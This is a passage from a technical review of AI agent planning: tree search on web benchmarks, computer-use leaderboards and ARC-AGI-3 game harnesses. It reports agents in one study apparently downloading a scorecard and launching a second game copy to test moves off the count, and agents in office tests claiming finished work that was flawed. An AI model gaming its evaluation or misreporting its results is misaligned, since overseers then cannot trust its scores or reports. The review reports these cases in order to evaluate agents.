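Memory provided about 16 points of the gain, the target about 8 and the formula between 1 and 2. This comparison did not include ALFWorld, so the gains there can't be divided the same way. In BabyAI, one of the grid games, d3 solved 13.6% of tasks when it had the target but no history, and 54.4% when it also had the last four actions.

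Kev also needed fewer actions in ALFWorld, averaging 19 instead of 40, but total model request time rose from 33 to 42 seconds per task. In the main experiments, GPT-6 Sol did not choose every action, so the results do not show whether the pair does better than the stronger model alone.

### What the simulations make easier

Mistakes do little lasting harm in most of these tests. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used model-written programs to plan in Atari games, and its harness returned the game to a saved checkpoint whenever the agent died or stopped making progress. The agent reached five of eight subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge, although the program correctly predicted the player's resulting position for only 48.7% of the chosen actions. MemPlan's cost formula considers how plausible a place is but ignores any damage that checking it might do, so it suits environments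 like ALFWorld, where mistakes do little harm. At the two locked doors, the formula could assign a low cost to unlocking the more plausible door, and the agent would lose its key.

The household agents also chose from short lists. MemPlan matched each planned action to a command that the simulator would currently accept, and BLaDe had 33 options to score in one ALFWorld decision. Such a list rules out most impossible actions before the agent starts to plan. Gemini had no such list in the board games and forfeited hundreds of games.

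Feedback was also exact. The tests for the board-game programs compared predictions with the true state, which in most trials included the hidden cards. ALFWorld reports clearly whether an action worked. MemPlan depends on this, because one failed search excludes a place for the rest of the episode. Song and Hoehndorf warn that unclear or misread feedback could lead MemPlan to exclude the right place. For example, if the translation model overlooked a mug on a crowded shelf, the agent would not search that shelf again during the episode.

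## Trials on websites and computer tasks

Websites are harder for agents than household simulations. An agent has no short list of accepted commands to choose from, and a single page can take more than 20,000 tokens to write out, as Lobo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *StructuredAgent*. Few sites confirm that a task is complete, and an agent usually can't undo placing an order or sending a message.

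### Returning to an earlier page

Much of a website's state, such as stock levels, other people's posts and the user's saved settings, is on a server that the agent cannot inspect. The browser's back button restores little of this, and it may lose the agent's place on the page and any typed text. Koh and colleagues' search program therefore returns to an earlier page by resetting the site and repeating the actions that led there.

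Suppose an agent on a copy of a classified ads site searches for bicycles, sorts them by price and opens the first ad. It is for a child's bicycle, so the evaluator gives the page a low score. To try the second ad, the program resets the site, repeats the search and sorting, and opens the second result.

Replay leads to the same state only if the reset restores everything and every action has the same result as before. On a live site, someone might post a cheaper bicycle in the meantime. The child's bicycle would then be second on the list, and the agent would open it again. The agent's own actions can also change the site in ways that reloading does not undo. If it saved the first advertisement to the user's favourites, the program would have to restore the site's database to remove it.

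A leftover setting can cause an agent to fail. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to add customers' positive reviews to a product description. It opened the product page, left to collect the reviews and returned to the product list. An earlier search filter was still active, so the product did not appear. A program that identified states by web address alone could treat the filtered and unfiltered lists as the same state.

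### The first large test of tree search

Koh and colleagues ran their best-first search on all 910 tasks in VisualWebArena and all 812 in WebArena, an earlier benchmark. WebArena uses working copies of an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map.

GPT-4o proposed the actions and scored the pages. To score a page, it rated screenshots of the run so far 20 times on the same three-point scale as WebDreamer, and the program averaged the ratings. The program stopped searching when a page scored above a set threshold or after 20 pages had been scored, then went to the best page it had found. The agent could take at most five actions per task.

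On the full VisualWebArena benchmark, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%, or about 68 more tasks. Without search, GPT-4o solved only 19.8% even when given a longer run of up to 30 actions. On WebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. With search, the open-weight model Llama 3 70B improved from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena, but GPT-4o scored the pages it reached, so Llama also benefited from a stronger model's judgement.

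The researchers then varied parts of the search on a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks. The subset was easier for the plain agent than the full benchmark, so these figures are comparable only with each other:

| Version | Success on the 200-task subset |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Search, scoring up to 5 pages | 32.0% |
| Search, scoring up to 20 pages | 37.0% |
| As above, but only one action deep | 32.0% |
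| As above, five actions deep, with one judgement per page | 28.5% |
| As above, with the true reward as evaluator | 43.5% |
| Best of about seven complete attempts | 30% |

Most of the gain from search disappeared when the evaluator made one judgement per page instead of averaging 20. Searching deeper also improved results, whereas WebDreamer did worse when it looked more than one action ahead. A likely reason is that this search visited real pages, while WebDreamer had to predict what pages would contain.

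The true reward is the benchmark's own test of whether the task is complete. An agent in ordinary use would not have this test, so the 43.5% result indicates how much a better evaluator might add. The result isn't an upper limit, because the true reward gives no credit for partial progress and so can't guide the search towards a finished task.

The last row of the table comes from re-ranking complete attempts with the same evaluator. Re-ranking stopped improving at about seven attempts. Five attempts used about as much computation as a search that scores five pages, and that search was ahead by only about four tasks out of 200. The larger search was ahead by about 14. Re-ranking is also harder to use on a live site, because the agent has to finish every attempt, including any purchases.

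Search helped less on long tasks. On the full benchmark, it raised success from 12.7% to 22.2% on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, but only from 10.2% to 14.9% on tasks that take ten or more. The limit of five actions made some of the longer tasks impossible.

For live sites, Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to keep the search away from irreversible actions. The classifier would have to block trial purchases but allow the one the user asked for. With the two doors, it would have to stop the search from unlocking either door to test it, then let the agent unlock one.

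Other changes to an agent raised scores more than tree search did. AgentOccam, which shortens the page text and simplifies the available actions, solved 43.1% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4-Turbo and no tree search, more than twice the 19.2% that GPT-4o achieved with search. The two methods could be combined, however, so search might still help a better agent.

### Searching over plans instead of clicks

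Many clicks on a page don't advance the task, so a search over single actions can use up its budget before it makes progress. *Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches over subplans, such as filtering a list by price. One model call proposes three subplans, and another model carries out the chosen one with as many clicks as it needs.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, with a search budget of ten and a maximum depth of five subplans. Its evaluator checks whether the agent completed the subplan (0 or 1), estimates progress towards the whole task (from 0 to 1), and multiplies the two scores. Even a promising subplan therefore scores zero if the agent fails to carry it out. The model can then rewrite the subplan and try again.

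With GPT-5-mini, Plan-MCTS, which searches over subplans, solved 55.3% of WebArena tasks, while the same kind of search over single actions solved 45.8%. With the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 38.8% and 29.3%. Plan-MCTS also took 28% fewer actions on the sites.

The comparison supports searching over subplans for agents that search. It doesn't show that search was worthwhile, because the researchers did not run GPT-5-mini without search. With GPT-4o, Plan-MCTS solved 39.2% of tasks, twice the rate of Koh and colleagues' search but lower than AgentOccam's. Some of Plan-MCTS's advantage came from giving the model that clicks a list of completed subplans instead of every earlier click. Restoring the full history lowered the success rate.

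*WebUncertainty*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), includes the missing comparison, although with older models. Its Monte Carlo tree search uses the model's stated confidence to decide how heavily to penalise a failed action, and expands up to ten nodes per subgoal. These are the results on all 812 WebArena tasks:

| Agent | GPT-4-Turbo | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam, without tree search | 43.1% | 38.4% |
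| WebPilot, an earlier tree-search agent | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| WebUncertainty | 46.9% | 40.1% |

With Qwen-Max, replacing the confidence rule with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search lowered WebUncertainty's score by 3.4 points, to below AgentOccam's. Search could therefore do better than a well-designed plain agent, but only by a few points and only with a suitable search rule. On 129 tasks on live websites, WebUncertainty solved six more than AgentOccam (63.6% versus 58.9%) but took longer per task (351 seconds versus 307).

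### Repairing a plan

StructuredAgent builds a tree of goals while it works. An AND node succeeds only if all its children succeed. To buy a coffee filter for less than $50, for example, the agent might have to search for coffee filters and then apply a price filter. An OR node holds alternative methods and succeeds as soon as one works. The program maintains the tree, and the language model expands nodes, checks whether a goal has been met and repairs parts that fail.

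At an OR node, the agent tries the option the model rates highest and turns to another only if that one fails. The agent is suitable for live sites because it doesn't explore several branches and then return to the best, but it can still make irreversible mistakes.

Lobo and colleagues tested StructuredAgent on 630 WebArena tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 53%, while AgentOccam solved 46% with the same model. StructuredAgent did better on the shopping and forum sites, but not on the map or code-hosting sites. On a separate set of 255 difficult tasks with stricter grading, StructuredAgent solved 35.7% and AgentOccam 27.8%. Neither solved any of the 48 tasks that involved more than one site. With Kimi K2 on 281 tasks, the two were almost equal, at 40.1% and 39.9%.

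The researchers removed parts of the system to find the source of the gains, testing on 100 Amazon shopping tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The trees rarely contained alternatives, averaging at most 0.6 OR nodes per task. Without repair, adding alternatives did not reliably help. On the 60 harder tasks, one automatic judge scored the version with alternatives at 13.3% and the version without them at 16.7%, a difference of two tasks.

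The agent recovered from failures mainly through repair. On the harder tasks, 37% of the full system's repair attempts succeeded. Repair also gave the agent more chances to act. On the 40 easier tasks, the versions with repair averaged 19 to 22 browser actions, and those without it averaged eight. The experiment does not separate the benefit of a better plan from that of continuing for longer. In the WebArena tests, StructuredAgent also took more time per task than AgentOccam.

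### Mapping a site in advance

Before ActionEngine receives any tasks, an agent explores the site and builds a state-machine graph. Each node is a type of page, and each edge is an operation such as opening a post or sorting a list. Two forum pages with different posts share a node because they have the same layout. The graph records how to read the posts but not their contents, so it doesn't grow with the amount of content.

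For each task, a language model writes a short Python program using these operations. If the program leaves out steps between pages, the system finds a route by running breadth-first search over the graph. It then runs the program without asking the model to choose each click, although the program can call the model to interpret text.

One task was to find the number of successful orders in each month from May to December 2022. ActionEngine wrote a loop that set the filters for one month, read the total and reset the filters before moving on. Claude Code chose one action at a time and did not reset the filters between months.

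Zhong and colleagues compared the two on 655 WebArena tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both. In a warm-up phase, they ran ActionEngine on one practice task generated from each of the benchmark's task templates, and a repair program corrected the graph whenever a run exposed a mistake. The test tasks used the same templates with different details. The repair program was off during the test, so each task had a single attempt.

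| Site | Claude Code | ActionEngine before warm-up | ActionEngine after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 92.4% | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Shop | 79.7% | 80.7% | 87.0% |
| Shop administration | 74.2% | 74.0% | 95.3% |
| Code hosting | 89.0% | 55.0% | 89.0% |
| All 655 tasks | 82.7% | 73.1% | 91.2% |

ActionEngine's overall lead therefore depended on the warm-up. Many of the corrections concerned the effects of actions. For example, the system learned that it had to wait for a table to refresh after applying a filter, and that it stayed on the editing page after saving a form. Claude Code had no comparable practice, so a fairer comparison would let it practise on the same tasks and keep notes.

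The cost savings are clearer. ActionEngine averaged $0.05 and 27 seconds per task, compared with $0.40 and 87 seconds for Claude Code. Exploring the four sites cost about $95 in total, and the savings would recover each site's share after 39 to 101 tasks, not counting the warm-up. The graph is therefore most useful to someone who will run many tasks on the same site.

Planning everything in advance also has a drawback, because the program must choose its search terms before seeing what the site returns. A step-by-step agent can read the results and try other words. About 22 of ActionEngine's failures were on tasks that depended on search results.

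The choice of plain agent made an even larger difference. With the same Claude Opus 4.6, AgentOccam solved 56.8% of the tasks, almost 26 percentage points below Claude Code. Both agents chose one step at a time, but Claude Code used browser commands and could read the page's underlying structure directly. A comparison with AgentOccam alone would have made ActionEngine's advantage look four times as large.

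### Plain agents in late 2026

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 82.7% on WebArena. This is a strong result for an agent without tree search, but the model is several releases behind the newest ones. The score is not directly comparable with earlier WebArena results because the researchers reviewed failed tasks by hand and accepted correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected.

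Newer models score close to the maximum on short browser tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in online versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They worked from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, without a search program. The score gives partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks completed perfectly. Two tasks that required following a drawn line accounted for most of the points the leading models lost. When the models could write code instead of using the browser, the best scored two to three points higher at a third to a half of the cost.

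OSWorld tests agents on a full desktop computer. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results up to early August, Claude Fable 5 solved 86.0% of tasks as a plain model. The leading entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, solved 90.2% using a larger harness that could also write code. The table does not name the agent's underlying model, so it is unclear how much the harness contributed.

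The leaderboard marks entries that use several complete attempts per task, and Agent S3 is the only entry above 70% with this mark. With GPT-5 alone, choosing the best of ten attempts raised Agent S3's score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 brought the best-of-ten score to 72.6% in December 2025. Three months later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.1% of tasks in one attempt as a plain model. The leaderboard does not record whether a harness searches within a single attempt, so leading entries without the mark may still use some form of search.

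Final results can hide mistakes made along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

OSWorld 2.0 uses longer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim or filling out a visa application. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, with up to 500 steps per task. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. Rates for completing every part of a task are much lower. The best in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* was about 20.6%, by the older Claude Opus 4.8.

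### Search with stronger models

Tree search clearly helped GPT-4o in 2024, but in the WebUncertainty tests it was already only slightly better than a good plain agent. None of these trials compares the two using one of the strongest models of late 2026, so the evidence does not show that tree search still helps. On short office tasks, any remaining gain must be small, because plain agents already score 98%.

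The ActionEngine comparison uses the most recent model. Its gain came from a record of which operations a site offered and what they did, much of it corrected during the warm-up, rather than from trying several branches and keeping the best. GATS also succeeded because it had exact information about actions and their effects. For websites, current evidence supports using an accurate record of how the site works more strongly than it supports tree search.

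Search can help more on longer tasks, but returning to an earlier step by replaying actions also requires more repetition. If a program had to return 20 times to step 250 of a 500-step task, it would repeat 5,000 actions. Restoring a saved copy of the computer would avoid this, but it would not reverse changes on a remote website.

The search would also need an evaluator that notices unfinished work. Current agents often fail to notice it in their own work. In the office tests, Artificial Analysis found 400 attempts that lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. If an evaluator made the same mistake, the search would stop at a faulty result without trying the alternatives.

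## Trials in games with unknown rules

ActionEngine had to discover that a table needs time to refresh after a filter, but it could draw on its language model's existing knowledge of tables and filters. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, removes that advantage. An agent gets a grid of coloured cells and a few controls, without instructions. Before it can plan, it has to work out which parts of the grid matter, what each action changes and what the goal is.

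### The games and their score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games with frames of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

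The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A version of the two-door building might show a small square in a corridor with two coloured bars. The player would have to find out that the square is the agent, the bars are locked doors and only one door can be opened, even if nothing on the screen changes when the key wears out.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. An agent's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with these first-time players. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, then:

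level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores 0. Successive levels have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed.

The score therefore differs from a success rate. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. An agent that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A score of 100% is also well above ordinary human play. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

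The score counts only actions in the game. An agent can write notes, run programs and simulate thousands of moves without adding to the count, so the score favours lookahead more than a measure that included time or money would. Mistakes also add fairly few actions, because an agent that loses can restart the level with one action, which in the two-door building would restore the key.

### Public and hidden games

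The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games are easier and exist mainly to show the format. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games. This carries a small risk of leaking the games, because their frames pass through the companies' servers. ARC Prize reserves the fully private games for its competition.

Official scores never include the public games. Agent designers can study those games, and a newer model may have seen them in training. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of them by replaying human moves.

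The foundation's early tests also showed that a harness can help on one game but not on another. Researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the whole public set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

Without such help, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two slightly newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In a typical failure, the model correctly identified what one action did but then used it to form a wrong theory of the game.

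### Exploring without a language model

An agent can make some progress without understanding a game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that builds a graph of visited states for the six games in an early preview of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The program divides each frame into regions of a single colour, hides anything that looks like a status bar, and identifies the state from the rest of the picture.

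Each node records which actions the program has tried there. If the current state has a promising untried action, the program takes it. Otherwise, it follows the shortest known path to a state that has one. In games that use clicks, it first tries regions whose size, shape and colour suggest a button, because a frame has 4,096 cells.

In five eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. When limited to 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 levels on the three private games, compared with 6 for random play and 5 for a system in which GPT-4.1 wrote code.

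The preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the later formula, an agent that needs 100 times as many actions as a person scores 0.01% for the level. The graph also depends on the frame showing the whole state, so it can merge situations that differ only in something hidden, such as whether a key has worn out.

### Writing the rules as a program

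In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a Python program as it played ARC-AGI-3 games. The program reconstructed the state, predicted the effect of each action, drew the expected frame and searched for a winning sequence of actions. Rodionov instructed Codex to run replay verification after every change, to keep replacing special cases with general rules, and to carry out plans through a tool that stops at the first wrong prediction.

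With GPT-5.5, this system scored 58.12% on the public games and completed 15 of the 25. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29% and completed eight. It played each game once.

The agents had broad access to the computer, and earlier versions of the harness had leaks. One agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game it was playing. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up scored actions. The copy would have given it an exact simulator, which the agents that Qian and colleagues studied rarely used well. Rodionov excluded these runs, removed the games' names from everything the agent could read, and blocked general internet access and second copies of the game.

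*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) added a way to decide what to investigate. Its system counts the effects of each action on each type of object. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has different effects, the program must be missing a variable. At the two doors, for example, unlocking would sometimes work and sometimes fail until the program included the key. The system explores these unexplained cases first. It scored 78.4% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5, and removing the counts lowered the score by 20 points.

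Courtis and colleagues describe the first result as a rise from 1.5%, but the baseline and the new score come from different games. The 1.5% matches Claude Opus 4.8's score on the semi-private games. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) reports that the model scored 4.8% on the easier public games with the standard harness. The improvement is still very large.

Schema, a system from July 2026, scored 98.98% on the public games. Lehmann and colleagues report that it keeps a full record of transitions, tests its Python program against that record, and searches the program once it passes. It also chooses some actions to distinguish between rival explanations. But the score combines two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, Claude Fable 5 replayed those that scored below 80, and the better result counted, so replaying could only raise the total.

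### Which parts of the system helped

These systems combine a program, tests, a planner and prompts, so their scores do not show which part is responsible. Rodionov therefore built four simpler versions of his agent and ran each once on the 25 public games:

- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable version must also maintain a Python model and planning code, in any form it likes.
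- The simplification version adds regular prompts to make the model shorter and more general.
- The verification version adds a fixed program structure, templates and tools for replay verification, which requires every cell of each predicted frame to match.

The table shows the scores, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets:

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
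|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (85) | 33.5% (92) | 30.6% (88) | 39.2% (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% (71) | 44.7% (73) | 53.1% (59) | 53.7% (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (36) | 51.2% (53) | 58.4% (34) | 65.6% (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% (17) | 69.7% (17) | 73.1% (14) | 74.8% (12) |

The model and its reasoning effort affected the score most. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row, while the best and worst versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points.

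Requiring a program did not reliably help. The executable version did worse than text notes in three of the four rows, including both GPT-5.5 rows. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Prompts to simplify raised the executable version's score in every row but the first. In the weakest setting, repeated rewriting may have damaged models that were only partly right.

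The verification version came first in all four rows. If the versions were equally good, a particular one would do this by chance about once in 256 times, so its consistent lead is better evidence than the size of any single gap. The gaps are uncertain because one game can change them substantially. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.8% on one game, but it scored between 48% and 100% on that game in the other three settings. A score of 90% would have raised its average by more than three points, which is more than its lead over text notes in that row.

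The cause of the verification version's lead is also unclear, because its program structure and templates changed along with the tests. No version had verification without simplification. The verification version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as text notes.

Rodionov then ran the text and verification versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an updated harness:

| Version and effort | Score | Unsolved levels | Actions | Weighted tokens |
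|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.3% | 5 | – | 32 million |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Text, maximum | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
| Verification, maximum | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

The human baselines for these levels total 17,135 actions. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol with text notes completed every public level in 41% fewer actions than that. Verification cut a further 2,353 actions but used more than three times as many weighted tokens.

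Every version could run Python, including the one that kept text notes, so the text agent could write a short search for a hard level and throw it away afterwards. The experiment shows that this agent didn't need to maintain a program from level to level, but not that it could have managed without any computation outside the model.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games. Hiding the games' names makes it harder for a model to recall them, but the model might still recognise a game from its frames.

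### Accurate rules and the wrong goal

Lehmann and colleagues asked who should maintain the program and when. In their system, Tycho, one agent always chooses the actions. They compared four arrangements using Claude Opus 4.8, with one run of the public games for each:

| Who maintains the program | Score | Levels completed | Predicted frames that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1% | 157 | – |
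| The acting agent, when it chooses | 85.4% | 162 | 13.9% |
| A second agent, when the first asks | 88.5% | 166 | 16.2% |
| A second agent, automatically after errors | 83.1% | 162 | 88.1% |

Of the three arrangements that used a program, the one with by far the most accurate predictions had the lowest score. This may be partly because its program was usable before only 52% of actions, compared with 84% and 89% for the others. The accuracy figures cover only actions for which a program could run.

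A program can also predict every move correctly without containing the right goal. In one game, the second agent wrote an accurate simulator of a gripper and some blocks, then guessed the winning arrangement from the display. The planner found routes to several arrangements the agent guessed, but none ended the level. After 314 actions, the agent had not completed any level. Replay verification couldn't help because the record contained no example of winning. The goal was discoverable, since the system completed all eight levels of the same game with automatic repair.

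A failed search can still reveal a mistake in the program's rules. In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol had to move pieces into sockets using pistons, and its program assumed that every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states the program could reach found no way to win. Since the level had to be winnable, a rule in the program had to be wrong. The agent guessed that a piston extends away from the surface that holds it, and tested this guess with the first action of its new plan. It finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132. A model that only proposed plausible next moves would not have had comparable proof that its rules were incomplete.

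### What the harness keeps between actions

The standard harness is much simpler. It gives every model the same short prompt and has it choose one action at a time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to what this harness discarded.

The harness kept each of the model's replies but deleted the private reasoning that preceded it, so the model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 frames. The human baseline averages 94 actions per level on the public games, so a model that took that many actions would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

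OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but its own products use these settings.

The same model also appears in Rodionov's follow-up, which gives four results at maximum effort on the same games:

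| What GPT-5.6 Sol had | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex with text notes | 96.0% |
| Codex with a verified program | 98.8% |

Better memory accounts for the first improvement. The much larger improvement, between the second and third rows, came with Codex, which also gave the language model access to files and Python and instructions to keep a written model of the game. Rodionov's harness allowed up to 1,500 actions on a level and sent the agent extra advice after repeated failures, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it suggests that retained reasoning alone was not enough for this language model.

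GPT-6 Astra needed much less help. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported its results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard one now let the model carry forward any notes it chose to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
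|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). More reasoning also made the runs cheaper because the model finished games in fewer actions.

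That result is hard to explain by retained private reasoning, since a model at this setting should produce little of it. Compaction or a fuller record of the game may have contributed more. ARC Prize compared whole harnesses, so its results do not separate these effects.

Constantin also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, scored with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

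ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. These models resemble the facts and rules of PDDL, but Astra kept them in its own text, and no separate program updated or checked them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

These results are better evidence than any score on the public games, because neither the public nor agent designers can study the semi-private games. They don't rule out training on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them.

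### Results from late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. Fable therefore leads on the standard harness, although Astra has the higher headline score. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts different settings for different companies as long as "the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

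The foundation's competition is a harder test of these methods because entrants must run an open model on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in December. The entry ran a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card for nine hours.

Frieder's agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the conversation exceeds the model's context. The test games don't change the model's weights, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its files and current conversation. Frieder attributes the score to many choices in design, training and computing efficiency, rather than mainly to any one of them.

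An earlier prizewinner in the same competition, from the team Tufa Labs, also let its model write code. In its account of the first milestone prize, ARC Prize notes that the model did worse with the team's handmade tools than when it improvised. The model was Qwen 3.6 27B, so such tools could hinder even a fairly small model.

Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison in November with four current models. This time, they ran each arrangement three times, which gives some idea of the variation between runs. Every arrangement averaged at least 98.7% on the public games, and the agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. The scores could no longer separate the arrangements, so the researchers compared actions and costs for a run of all 25 games:

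| Model | Actions without a program | Actions with automatic repair | Cost without a program | Cost with automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

In games played under both arrangements, automatic repair reduced the number of actions by about 5% for the two GPT models, 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14% for Claude Fable 5.2. But totals for identical runs varied by several percent, so most differences among the arrangements that used a program were too small to interpret.

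The models differed in whether they used a program voluntarily. When GPT-6.2 Sol could choose whether to use one, 34% of its actions matched a plan from Tycho's planner. The Claude models almost never used the planner unless the system built a program for them, though they sometimes wrote their own search code. With automatic repair, 42% to 79% of all actions matched a plan, depending on the model.

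### Explicit state or better memory

These trials may show that explicit state still matters and that strong models now write it for themselves. Astra's shorthand is the clearest sign of this, and Frieder's files of confirmed rules are similar. Verification's consistent lead in Rodionov's tests also suggests that a correct record of the rules is useful.

The other reading is that memory matters more than planning machinery. Astra gained 36 points at maximum effort when ARC Prize changed what the harness preserved, with no outside planner or verifier. Results on the public games from PRO-LONG, a system that Lehmann and colleagues describe, also support this reading. PRO-LONG appends every observation, action and result to a log, which a coding agent can search with ordinary tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 94.7% with it in one pass. PRO-LONG neither requires an executable model nor provides an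 interface for one, though its agents sometimes wrote transition programs and breadth-first searches anyway.

The evidence favours the second reading as the explanation for the largest jumps in the official scores. The standard harness already let Astra carry notes forward, so it could have passed a complete description of the state from one turn to the next, yet it scored far lower than with the adapter. Either its notes left out something it later needed, or working from notes alone was harder than working from the fuller record.

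But the full record of a game is a poor guide to the next move until someone has worked out which changes matter. Astra seems to have used its memory to hold a summary of those changes. Nobody has tested how much this summary contributed. One test would be to keep the adapter and replace the model's description of the state with a corrected or scrambled one, as Chen and Chen did with predictions in ALFWorld.

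The main argument now for using an external verifier or planner is that it saves actions. In Tycho's November runs, automatic repair cost about $0.25 to $0.55 for each action it saved. That is poor value in a game where a wrong move only adds a turn, but very good value if the wrong move would have used up the only key.

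## Reliability over repeated runs

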